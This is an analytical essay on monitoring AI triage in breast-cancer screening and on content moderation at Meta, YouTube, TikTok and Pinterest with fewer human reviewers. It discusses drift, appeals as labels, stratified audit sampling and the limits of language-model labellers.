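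Confirming that a woman did not have cancer takes even longer. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian study, counted an exam as negative only after two further normal screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up.

Several of the results above have no such confirmation. AITIC's main outcomes were workload, detection and recalls, and the German study's headline results were detection and recalls. Neither set includes interval cancers. Misses on chest X-rays are even harder to confirm, because although a missed lung cancer will eventually appear in a registry, nobody keeps a register of missed pneumonias or collapsed lungs, and many of these heal or are found at another hospital. The silent trial's 31 misses are based on expert opinion, as most of the labels would be for any program that reads chest X-rays on its own.

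### Watching for drift

None of these studies documents a gradual decline in accuracy after deployment, but they could easily have missed one because they mostly compare one period before the change with one period after it. They do record abrupt changes made by people.

The Danish programme raised its threshold in May 2022, so a larger share of exams went to one radiologist instead of two. The recall rate fell from 3.09% in the year before AI to 2.72% under the first threshold and 2.29% under the second. Some of this drop may be a return to normal, since the rate in the previous screening round was 2.5%. Invasive cancers also fell from 84.9% to 79.6% of those found at screening, so a model trained on the newer records would have relatively more in-situ cancers in its training data.

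Software updates can also change performance. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on Norwegian exams. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% before. A programme that tested the update only against its radiologists' findings would see a clear improvement. It would need registry data to see that the update was no better at flagging cancers the radiologists had not found at screening.

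MASAI and AITIC both used version 1.7 of the software, and the Danish programme has since moved to a 2.1 release. The last woman joined MASAI in December 2022, and the results on interval cancers appeared more than three years later. Programmes are therefore likely to have good evidence about a version only after they have stopped using it.

Gefter said in the 2025 debate that autonomous reading would require reliable, continuous detection of drift in real time, and that no such method exists. A hospital can immediately track figures such as the share of exams the software flags or the average score. But these figures may hardly change if the software begins to miss one kind of tumour, just as the review queue in the million-post example stayed the same when coded threats appeared.

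Screening registries already collect much of the data a programme needs to monitor AI triage. The Danish Quality Database for Mammography Screening tracks recalls, false positives, detection, the share of cancers that are small or invasive, and interval cancers in the first and second years after a normal exam. The early indicators can mislead when read alone. If software started to miss cancers, recalls and detection would both fall, and the programme might conclude that its specificity had improved or that fewer women had cancer. The problem would become clear a year or two later, when interval cancers rose.

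Interval cancers would reveal a deterioration only if there were enough of them. A programme that screens 50,000 women can expect about 88 at the rate in MASAI's control group, and chance could easily move that number by 18 in either direction. The programme could therefore miss a one-fifth rise in the rate, which is as large as the margin MASAI was designed to rule out. Pooling data from several programmes would help if they recorded which software version and threshold applied to each exam.

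Medical device regulators place much of the responsibility on manufacturers. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires them to collect evidence on how their products perform after sale and to report serious incidents. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can approve in advance a manufacturer's plan for making and testing software changes. But a missed cancer can be reported as an incident only if someone connects the later diagnosis with the exam that the software marked as normal. It is also unclear who would be responsible if no radiologist read that exam. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, the Stanford radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong says that autonomous reading needs a clear legal and regulatory framework, which does not yet exist.

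## What platform records show about moderation with fewer human reviewers

There seems to be no trial of content moderation comparable to MASAI, so most of what outsiders know about moderating with fewer people comes from the platforms' own reports. These count the posts a platform acted on, which is a poor guide to how many it should have acted on. But they cover a period when platforms lost reviewers almost overnight, for a reason unrelated to the quality of their software.

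### Spring 2020

In March 2020, Facebook and YouTube began sending reviewers home because of the Covid-19 pandemic. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options the company then had. It could limit enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would leave more violations online, or it could let software remove more videos by itself, knowing that some of them broke no rules. YouTube chose the second and accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular.

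Facebook also relied more on software, but its totals rose for some kinds of content and fell for others. The table's YouTube figures come from Tubefilter (2020) and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the rest come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020).

| Items removed or otherwise acted on | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
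|---|---|---|
| YouTube, all videos | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| YouTube, violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Facebook, hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 25.4 million | 15.1 million |
| Facebook, suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Instagram, suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
| Instagram, child nudity and exploitation | 1 million | 479,400 |

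YouTube's software normally sends suspicious videos to human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. Each of those decisions labels as harmless a video that the classifier found suspicious, and YouTube uses human review to train its systems. In the second quarter of 2020, YouTube removed many suspicious videos without human review. A wrongly removed video could then usually get a "harmless" label only if its creator appealed, and YouTube reinstated just 161,000 videos on appeal. The supply of these labels probably shrank a lot, although YouTube doesn't say how many videos its remaining reviewers cleared.

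Even so, the episode provides little evidence about how a shortage of labels affects a classifier. YouTube deliberately set its systems to remove more videos, so mistakes would have risen on the first day even with the same model. Harm from poorer training data would appear only after YouTube retrained the model, and by September it was already bringing reviewers back.

Facebook's self-harm figures come closer to showing what human reviewers contribute. Rosen (2020), the company's vice president for integrity, wrote in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that it relied heavily on people to review self-harm and child exploitation content. Reviewers also helped improve the software that finds identical or nearly identical copies. A decision about one image can therefore lead to the removal of many copies, which stay up if nobody makes that decision. This may help explain why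 the amount of self-harm content Instagram acted on fell by almost four fifths.

The figures recovered as reviewers returned. Facebook acted on 1.3 million pieces of self-harm content in the third quarter and 2.5 million in the fourth, while Instagram's total rose from 1.3 million to 3.4 million. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (2021) attributes both increases to greater reviewer capacity. The quick recovery suggests that the main problem in the spring was a shortage of reviewers and that the software had suffered no lasting damage.

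These totals also vary widely for other reasons. The number of pieces of self-harm content Facebook acted on had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, which was mostly over before the reviewers went home. Rosen adds that reviewers prioritized the most harmful posts, so the harm to users may have grown less than the totals suggest.

The trend for hate speech was the opposite, which Rosen attributes to better detection in English and wider use of automation in languages such as Spanish, Arabic and Burmese. The share of hate speech that Facebook found before any user reported it rose from 89% to 95%. That share does not measure sensitivity, because it excludes hate speech that neither the software nor any user flagged.

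Because of the shortage, Facebook also could not estimate how often users saw graphic violence or adult nudity that quarter. The number of pieces of graphic violence it acted on fell by 10 million, and without the estimate nobody could tell whether users were seeing more of it.

### Appeals as labels

When a user appeals and a person reviews the post, the platform gets a new label. Appeals matter most where software removes posts on its own. Reviewers see the posts that score between the two thresholds described earlier, so the classifier's most confident removals get a human label only if someone appeals.

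Between the first and second quarters of 2020, appeals against YouTube's removals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. If the second quarter included as many appeals as the first, with the same success rate, then about three quarters of the additional appeals succeeded. Creators appealed fewer than 3% of the second quarter's 11.4 million removals, so the share of appeals that succeeded is not a reliable estimate of the share of all removals that were mistakes.

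People who appeal differ from those who don't. Someone who uploads spam usually knows it and doesn't appeal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views, so many owners had little reason to contest the removal. YouTube had also stopped issuing strikes, which are penalties against a channel, for most videos removed without human review. This change was fairer to creators but gave them less reason to appeal.

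The number of mistakes therefore depends on the share of wrongly removed videos whose owners appeal, a figure YouTube does not have. If all of these owners appealed, YouTube made 161,000 mistakes, or 1.4% of removals. If one in five did, it made about 805,000, or 7%. If one in twenty did, it made 3.2 million, or 28%.

Changes over time are more informative if people's willingness to appeal stays about the same. YouTube reinstated about 7 videos per 1,000 removals in the first quarter and 14 in the second, so its error rate probably about doubled. It may have more than doubled, since creators had less reason to appeal.

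Appeals data cannot be reliably compared over time if the platform changes access to appeals. Facebook recorded far fewer appeals in the same quarter because it could not always offer them, so the drop is not evidence that its decisions improved.

A classifier can learn a lot from successful appeals because they identify posts that it confidently misjudged. But appeals come disproportionately from people who understand the process, speak a language the platform handles well and care enough to object. A classifier trained mainly on appeals would therefore mostly get better at judging posts by people like them.

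Appeals reveal little about violations that a platform wrongly leaves up, because the person who posted the violation has no reason to appeal and the people it harms may never see it. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on the duties of online platforms, partly corrects this by letting a user who reported a post contest the platform's decision to keep it. The platform may not settle these complaints by automated means alone, which guarantees some human involvement in the EU even if a company automates everything else. Users can also take disputes to certified outside bodies, whose decisions do not bind the platform.

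But these complaints come only from people who saw a post and objected to it, so violations in private groups of like-minded people would still get no label.

Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that rules on a small selection of cases, can also consider posts that the company left up. Its rulings help clarify what a rule means, but the cases are too few and too deliberately chosen to support an estimate of the error rate. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the board asks for regular audits of how language models perform, followed by retraining with people involved.

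### Language models in place of reviewers

Platforms lost reviewers in 2020 because of an emergency, but since 2025 Meta has been deliberately replacing them with much better software. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes an early step, in which language models took posts out of reviewers' queues when highly confident that the posts broke no rules. This gives reviewers more time for likely violations, but those posts get no human label.

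In December 2025, Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would move to these models over the next few years and reduce human review wherever the models could do the job. In March 2026, the company said it would also rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied reviewers.

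The best-known estimate of how far Meta has automated human review comes from the Financial Times. According to heise online's account of the report, language models already handle half of all requests for human review, and Meta wants them to handle 90% for certain kinds of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises the same report but says the models reached the halfway mark in 2025, so the pace of automation is uncertain. Informants told the newspaper that Meta's main motive was to help pay for its AI investments, which Meta denies.

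Losing half of the requests for human review may remove less than half of the useful labels, because the models may have taken mostly obvious cases. Losing nine in ten would be more serious, because the models would then also be deciding many of the difficult cases.

Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when they enforce the rules, and find 10% more violations. If, for example, people made 100 mistakes in every 1,000 removals and found 700 of every 1,000 violations, the new systems would make 87 mistakes and find 770 violations. That would improve both figures, which changing the removal threshold alone normally cannot do.

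Both figures are averages, though, and Meta has not given the error rates behind them. A model could be much better than people at recognising scams in English but worse at judging satire in Amharic, and still be 13% better on average.

The figures also depend on who decided what counted as a mistake. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using the system. This is a sensible test, but it needs a continuing supply of careful human labels. It would also make the system look more accurate than it is if the reviewers could see its answer first, as in the annotation experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. Meta does not say whether they can.

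Some of Meta's other results suggest that automation can find violations that human review never labelled. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details that no review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If people check a sample of these detections, the platform gains labels for cases that its reviewers used to miss. However, these results come from early tests, and Meta chose which ones to publish.

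Meta's regular reports show no obvious deterioration either. By its own measure, enforcement precision, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the figures for the first half of 2026 at around 91% and 92%. But since January 2025, Meta has also raised the thresholds for automatic removal and sometimes required several layers of review. Those changes should raise precision whether or not people do the reviewing, and they may let more violations through.

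### What employees describe

Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) summarises interviews that the Guardian published on 25 November 2026, in which several Meta employees gave a less favourable account. They said that the AI systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and often remove posts that break no rules. One had tried several times to report a problem to a moderation team and found that the whole team had gone.

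Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the newspaper as reporting that some teams had lost "half or two-thirds of their staff". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, describes these as the shares of staff that remained. If a team lost two-thirds of its staff, only one-third remained, so the second description would make the team seem twice as large as it is.

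The account of the cuts comes only from unnamed employees. They are well placed to know that a team has disappeared or that mistakes are reaching them, but because their work mostly involves handling problems, they can't easily tell whether mistakes have become more common per decision. The Financial Times reported similar complaints, including that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta rejects.

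One employee argued that software can make mistakes on a larger scale because it works faster than people. This is compatible with Meta's figures. If a system makes 13% fewer mistakes per removal but removes 15% more posts, the number of wrongful removals stays about the same, and if it removes still more, the number rises. A software fault can also affect every decision at once, while a careless reviewer affects only the posts he reviews. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

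The disagreement over languages is harder to resolve. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the earlier ones covered about 80 languages. The employees say the systems perform poorly in languages other than English. Both may be right, since a system can cover a language but still misclassify posts that depend on slang or local politics. Error rates for each language would settle the matter if they were measured on posts that native speakers had labelled without seeing the model's output.

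The Guardian also cited Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, which documented 210 incidents of account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. As Bot Mutiny points out, the Guardian's report does not say how many of them involved AI. Meta said most of the takedowns in Brazil complied with court orders or electoral rules. The group may also have received more complaints because more people had heard of it, or because there were more elections. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure the software's accuracy.

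Whether Meta corrects mistaken removals may matter as much as how many it makes. Employees said it had become harder to reach anyone at Meta who could fix an error in a complicated case. Meta replies that users can appeal. It has promised that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but it has not promised this for every removed post. If language models settle most other appeals, Meta will have fewer human decisions of the kind that, according to the Financial Times, it used to help train those models.

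### Job cuts at TikTok and elsewhere

TikTok is also cutting moderation staff. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university's information integrity centre, reports that in July 2026 the company revealed plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, most of them in trust and safety, as it adopted new technology. It had already made several rounds of cuts to its moderation team in Singapore. TikTok may also hand some of the work to business partners, so the number of human decisions could fall less sharply than the number of employees.

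Job losses can also affect training more directly than they affect moderation. RMIT reports that in February 2026 Meta ended a contract that had employed more than 1,000 annotators in Kenya. Annotators label data specifically to train AI. A company that keeps its moderators but dismisses its annotators may have fewer good labels even if its review queues don't change.

A strong argument for these cuts is that they spare people from harmful work. Moderators have to watch beheadings, child abuse and suicides, often for low pay, and RMIT mentions a group of 140 former moderators whom doctors diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Keeping people in this work only to produce training data would be hard to defend. A platform could reduce the harm by asking people to label a modest random sample and letting software handle the rest, although some of the sample would still be disturbing.

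The EU's Digital Services Act could help outsiders judge the effect of the cuts. It requires very large platforms to publish, twice a year, how many people moderate in each official EU language and indicators of their automated systems' accuracy in each. Suppose a platform halved its Dutch-speaking moderators but kept its Danish-speaking ones. If its software then became less accurate in Dutch but not in Danish, this would be some of the best public evidence that losing reviewers harms moderation.

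The comparison would have weaknesses. A count of moderators does not show how many decisions they make or whether they label training data. An error rate based on successful appeals would have the problems described above. The duty also covers only the EU's official languages, so the comparison would not test the employees' concerns about most of the languages spoken on Meta's platforms.

### When the rules and the language change

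Classifiers would become outdated even on a platform that kept all of its reviewers. One cause is label drift after a rule change. In August 2020, Facebook extended its hate speech policy to cover images of blackface and certain stereotypes about Jewish people. A classifier trained on the archive would have kept applying the old policy until people relabelled the old posts or labelled enough new ones.

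Lists of banned accounts also become outdated. Meta announced in late 2025 that it would keep reviewing the accounts it had banned, partly to make sure it was not enforcing policies that no longer existed. Earlier that year, it had audited its automated systems and turned off those that made too many mistakes while it worked on them. The company had estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta doesn't say how many of those mistakes came from outdated training rather than from thresholds that had always been too low.

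Changes in language are harder to notice because nobody announces them. According to the Financial Times, Meta's older tools struggled with satire and shifts in everyday speech. Meta says its newer systems can follow changes in code words, slang and the meanings of emoji. This is plausible because language models learn from far more text than any archive of moderation decisions contains. But a model may still not understand a code word that users invented last week, especially if they chose it to fool the model.

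Language models may also be easier to adapt to new rules than classifiers are. Meta trained its first ones on the text of its Community Standards, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Pinterest staff, 2026) describes how Pinterest gives its model written policy instructions. When a rule changes, engineers can rewrite the instructions without first collecting thousands of new examples. People still need to label some posts under the new rule to check that the model applies it as intended, but far fewer posts than training a new classifier would require.

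This is probably the best reason to think that moderation can manage with fewer human labels than before. It also creates a new source of label drift, because a platform can replace the model overnight. The Financial Times reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. If Meta keeps both models' decisions as labels, the archive could contain a sudden change in standards at the switch, even though neither the rules nor the users changed then.

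Reviewers' standards can shift just as abruptly. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta's estimates of how often users saw nudity and graphic violence rose on both Facebook and Instagram. The company attributed this largely to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how people labelled the posts used for the estimates. The same thing happened with nudity on Instagram in the next quarter, when the estimate rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Either reviewers had been missing violations, or the new training changed what they counted as a violation. Either way, Meta's classifiers may have learned from labels that its reviewers would no longer give.

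Meta credits language models with a later fall in its estimate of nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026. But in March 2026 it had announced that AI would help produce these estimates, starting with its next reports. If similar models remove posts and label the sample used for the estimates, they could miss the same violations in both tasks, and the estimate would then have fallen more than the actual share of views containing nudity.

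## How small random samples and audits measure what automation misses

A platform can find out what its classifier misses without returning to its old volume of human review. In the example of a million posts, it would learn more about missed violations from a few thousand labels on randomly chosen unflagged posts than from another million labels on flagged ones.

### What 5,000 labels can measure

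Suppose reviewers audit 5,000 of the 980,000 unflagged posts, which include 2,000 violations. The reviewers should find about 10. Each post in the sample stands for 196 posts, so 10 violations imply about 1,960 missed violations overall and a sensitivity of 80%.

Another random sample might have contained six or 15 violations. Allowing for this, the 95% confidence interval for the number of missed violations runs from about 940 to 3,600, which puts sensitivity between 69% and 90%. The relative error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of violations reviewers find, so halving the range takes about four times as many labels. With 20,000 labels, reviewers should find about 41 violations and could place sensitivity between 75% and 85%.

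At half a minute per post, one reviewer could label the 5,000 posts in just over a working week. A platform a hundred times larger, with the same proportions of violations and flags, would need the same number of labels to get the same range.

An audit can also reveal a new kind of violation, such as the coded threats that left the review queue unchanged in the earlier example. In the next audit, reviewers would find about 36 violations instead of 10, including about 25 coded threats. Those are too few to train a classifier, but once reviewers know the phrase, engineers can search for it and collect hundreds more.

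Reviewers' mistakes can distort the result because violations are so rare. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless post in 1,000 as a violation, they will report about 15 violations instead of 10, and the estimate of sensitivity will drop to 73%. A second reviewer can correct most of these errors by rechecking the 15 posts. Violations that the first reviewer missed are harder to find, since they could be anywhere among the other 4,985.

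The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of accuracy but does not define accuracy, so they need not report sensitivity. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, warn that a platform could choose whichever measure makes it look best. In the million-post example, the classifier classifies 98.6% of posts correctly, but one that flagged nothing would classify 99% correctly. Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report both sensitivity and the share of flags that are correct.

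### Sampling risky posts more often

A simple random sample works poorly for the rarest violations. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube measures the share of videos that break each of its rules. To estimate a share to within 20%, reviewers need to find roughly 100 violations. Finding that many among the unflagged posts in the example would take about 50,000 labels. Simple random samples usually contained none of the rarer violations on YouTube.

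The solution is to sample risky items more often and weight the results to correct for it. Suppose that 80,000 of the unflagged posts scored just below the threshold and include 1,600 of the missed violations, while the other 900,000 include only 400. Reviewers label 2,500 posts from each group. They should find about 50 violations in the first group, where each sampled post represents 32 posts, and about one in the second, where each represents 360. Multiplying each count by the number of posts it represents and adding the results gives roughly 2,000 missed violations, which matches the true total. The estimate from these 5,000 labels is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 10,000 posts.

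Wei and colleagues recommend this method, called stratified sampling, for estimating sensitivity. It also lets reviewers find unexpected violations among items with low scores. If the coded threats all had low scores, reviewers would find about 15 violations in the second group instead of one.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* describes a version with a separate weight for every item, which Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has run daily for more than a year. Pinterest wants to know its violation prevalence, meaning the share of views that went to rule-breaking content. It gives each image or video a weight equal to its views multiplied by a risk score from its safety models, plus a small constant so that nothing has a zero chance of selection. An item's draw probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.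 With a label of 1 for a violation and 0 for anything else, the estimate is:

estimated prevalence = sum of (views × label ÷ draw probability) / sum of (views ÷ draw probability)

Both sums run over the sampled items. An item twice as likely to be sampled counts half as much, so sampling risky items more often does not inflate the result. Each sum is unbiased, meaning it would average to the right value over many repeated samples, and in a large sample their ratio is very nearly unbiased. The risk score affects which items get labeled but is never used as a label.

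In three policy areas, this weighting raised the share of violations in Pinterest's sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with weighting by views alone. When people label the sample, the higher share should also reduce the low-prevalence effect, in which people are more likely to overlook violations when they are rare.

Weighting a sample more heavily toward high-risk items can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 300,000 items and 10,000 labels, weighting by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. When the score was raised to the fourth power, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few low-scoring items had been sampled despite their very low odds, and each counted so heavily that it could greatly change the estimate.

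When Pinterest's researchers made the simulated risk score much worse at recognising violations, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but its interval widened by 63%. An outdated classifier therefore makes this kind of audit less precise without biasing it, whereas a review queue chosen by the same classifier would contain fewer of the violations.

Some uploaders deliberately make videos that YouTube's classifier scores low. Liu's remedy is to draw between a tenth and half of the sample regardless of score, which limits how heavily any one video can count. Calculating prevalence before reviewers finish can also bias the result. If violations take longer to confirm than harmless videos take to clear, the estimate will be too low.

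### A language model as the labeller

Pinterest has a language model label the sample, which cuts the cost per label by about 95% and delivers results within a day. When people did this work, the company could afford it only monthly or quarterly. Pinterest now labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area, enough to detect weekly changes in prevalence of about 5% to 6.5%.

Pinterest still has people check the model. Before it publishes a new measure internally, its policy experts label a gold set, and the model's labels must come close enough to theirs. The company also compares the model's prevalence estimate with one based on the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people label a random subset of the daily sample, and the experts periodically refresh the gold set.

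Pinterest's researchers compared the F1 scores of several labellers on gold sets for two policy areas. A majority vote of three language models scored 1.8 and 0.6 points below a single trained reviewer, while a majority vote of three reviewers scored about three points above. In the first policy area, the share of violations caught was 14 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.6 than for the reviewer and four points higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though newer models have since overtaken both. If a platform replaced a model that catches 90% of violations with one that catches 72%, measured prevalence could fall by a fifth with no change in what users saw.

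False alarms can distort the estimate even more. If the labeller catches a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless views, then:

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

Suppose that true prevalence is 0.1%, r is 90% and f is 0.1%. Measured prevalence is then 0.19%, almost double the truth, because harmless views are so common that a tiny error rate produces more false detections than there are true ones. A platform that knows r and f can reverse the calculation:

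true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

But the gold set is a poor source for f. In the first policy area, the false alarm rate of three models voting together was 2.7 points lower than the single reviewer's, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless items. At that rate, on ordinary content with a prevalence of 0.1%, the reviewer would raise 27 false alarms for every real violation. The gold set presumably contains many borderline items, so it is good for comparing labellers but unsuitable for estimating how often they wrongly flag ordinary content such as recipes and holiday photos. This is why Pinterest estimates error rates from the random part of the sample that people label.

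A gold set also becomes outdated. If the rules change and the gold set does not, a model that correctly applies the new rules will be marked wrong, and one that still applies the old rules will pass. A model that cannot recognise a code word that appeared last month can get a perfect score on a gold set from last year. Engineers who keep adjusting the model's instructions against the same few thousand items may also end up with instructions that work less well on other items. Adding new random cases deals with all three problems, but people have to label them.

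The more serious danger is that the labeller shares the classifier's blind spots. Suppose a language model labels the 5,000 unflagged posts in the audit and misses eight of the 10 violations for the same reasons the classifier did. The platform would estimate 392 missed violations and a sensitivity of 95%, although the true sensitivity is 80%. If the labeller shared every blind spot, it would find no violations, and measured sensitivity would be 100%, as it was when nobody checked unflagged posts.

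Human checks might not quickly reveal that the model missed eight violations. Rechecking the two it found would uncover no errors, because both are genuine. If people also labelled a random 500 of the other posts, they would find, on average, fewer than one of the eight. To detect the problem, they would have to label most of the sample themselves, or concentrate on posts where other evidence, such as a user report or an unrelated model's label, conflicts with the model's label, and weight the results to correct for that selection.

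Pinterest's researchers state that their labeller is independent of the models that enforce the rules, but they do not test whether it makes the same mistakes they do. Separate models lower the risk of shared mistakes but do not remove it, because two models trained on similar text may misread the same slang.

### How Meta measures prevalence and precision

Meta's prevalence figures also come from a sample of views. Facebook (2019) compares the method to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. A post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once. Reviewers label the sample, and prevalence is the share of sampled views that were of violating content. Prevalence includes violations that neither the software nor any user had noticed, which a count of removals cannot.

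By 2021, Facebook was finding more than 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this figure, its proactive rate, does not show what the company misses, and called prevalence its most important metric. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* reports that, according to leaked documents, Facebook acted on 3 to 5% of hate speech, an estimate the company disputes. Both figures could be correct. If users post 1,000 pieces of hate speech and Facebook removes 40, of which its software found 39 first, the proactive rate is over 97% and sensitivity is 4%. Low prevalence does not prove that a platform catches most violations either, because prevalence can be low simply because most posts have nothing to do with hate speech.

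A platform can calculate its sensitivity by dividing the number of violations it removed by the total number of violations, which it can estimate from a sample. Wei and colleagues suspect that large companies already do this internally. Outsiders cannot do it with Meta's figures, because Meta publishes the share of views that went to violating posts, not the share of posts that were violations.

Counting views makes sense if harm grows with audience size. It suits graphic videos better than threats, since a threat read only by its victim may do more harm than an insult that thousands scroll past. An audit also needs a definition that a reviewer can apply to a single post. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it could not provide the kind of prevalence figures for misinformation that it provides for content that breaks its rules.

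Prevalence does not count the harmless posts that Meta removes by mistake, so the company also estimates enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label a sample of removed content, sometimes with two reviewers per item and a third to settle disagreements. The estimate covers most of the company's enforcement.

Meta's precision of about 91% on Facebook is an average weighted heavily toward spam. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 8 million posts for violence with 60% precision, overall precision would still be about 91%. Meta therefore measures precision separately for each kind of violation when it estimates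 the number of wrongful removals. Publishing those figures would be more informative than publishing only the average.

A low error rate can still mean many mistakes. Meta reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in the third quarter of 2025. That allows for up to 100 million wrongful removals per 100 billion items.

### When reviewers get new training

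Even a random sample can give misleading trends if the people labelling it change their standards. Facebook's *Understanding the Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2018) warned that changes in its rules, processes and methods could affect its metrics. Meta's later reports record several cases of label drift.

Measured prevalence of violent and graphic content rose on Facebook in the second quarter of 2024. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes the rise to better training for the people who label the samples, and says that violating content on the platform did not increase. Measured nudity rose on Instagram a year later, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) also attributes the increase to better measurement. Measured nudity on Instagram rose again in each of the next two quarters, largely because of the changes to reviewer training described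 earlier. Those changes also help explain a rise in measured bullying on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025.

The figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook are harder to interpret because enforcement also changed. The first two figures in the table come from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, and the rest come from Meta.

| Period | Share of views | What had changed |
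|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.09% | Meta had loosened its rules and enforcement in January |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Efforts to reduce mistaken removals, then new reviewer training |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the news |

Meta's figure for violent content roughly tripled in under a year. Some of the increase was real, since Meta accepts that its efforts to make fewer mistakes let more violent content through in the second quarter. Some came from reviewers labelling the third-quarter sample differently. Meta does not say how much each contributed, so outsiders cannot tell whether users saw twice as much violent content as before or only slightly more.

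A platform can separate the two effects by keeping its old samples and relabeling them. If newly trained reviewers relabel last spring's sample and prevalence for that spring rises from 0.10% to 0.15%, the reviewers account for the whole difference. Pinterest similarly relabels older samples from time to time after it changes a policy or the model's instructions. Meta may do this too, which would explain how it could rule out a real increase in nudity on Instagram, but its reports do not describe the method.

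### AI in Meta's own measurements

The report for the first half of 2026 was the first due after Meta announced that AI would help measure prevalence. Meta does not mention AI's role in the measurement in its overview, so readers cannot tell from it whether people, a language model or both labelled the samples, or whether the method changed partway through.

The measured fall in nudity on Facebook could therefore come partly from a change of labeller. Violent content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram over the same months. That rise makes it less likely that the new labeller misses violations of every kind, but it could still be weaker on nudity alone.

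Meta could settle the question by having people and the model label the same sample for one or two quarters and publishing both sets of results. Pinterest runs a similar check whenever it updates its risk score. It calculates prevalence with both the old and new scores to confirm that the estimates agree.

### How many human labels a model that reads the rules still needs

Language models can apply written rules, so a shortage of past decisions may matter much less for them than it did for older classifiers. Pinterest's system supports much of this claim. Its model labels the whole daily sample using instructions of about 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per policy, without a large archive of earlier human labels to learn from.

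Past decisions are still useful. When Pinterest's experts find that the model has wrongly flagged something, they add the case to the gold set and use it to improve the instructions. Meta reportedly used appeal decisions in training, which suggests that it also expected past decisions to add something to the written rules.

Measuring how well a model works still takes human labels, and more detailed measurements take more of them. If people have identified 100 violations, a platform can estimate a sensitivity of around 90% to within about six percentage points. A platform with 10 rules and 50 languages would need a set of 100 violations for each rule in each language, or 500 sets. If 0.1% of content breaks each rule and weighted sampling raises that share tenfold in the sample, people would have to label about 10,000 items for each set, or five million in total. At half a minute each, this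 would keep about 21 reviewers busy for a year.

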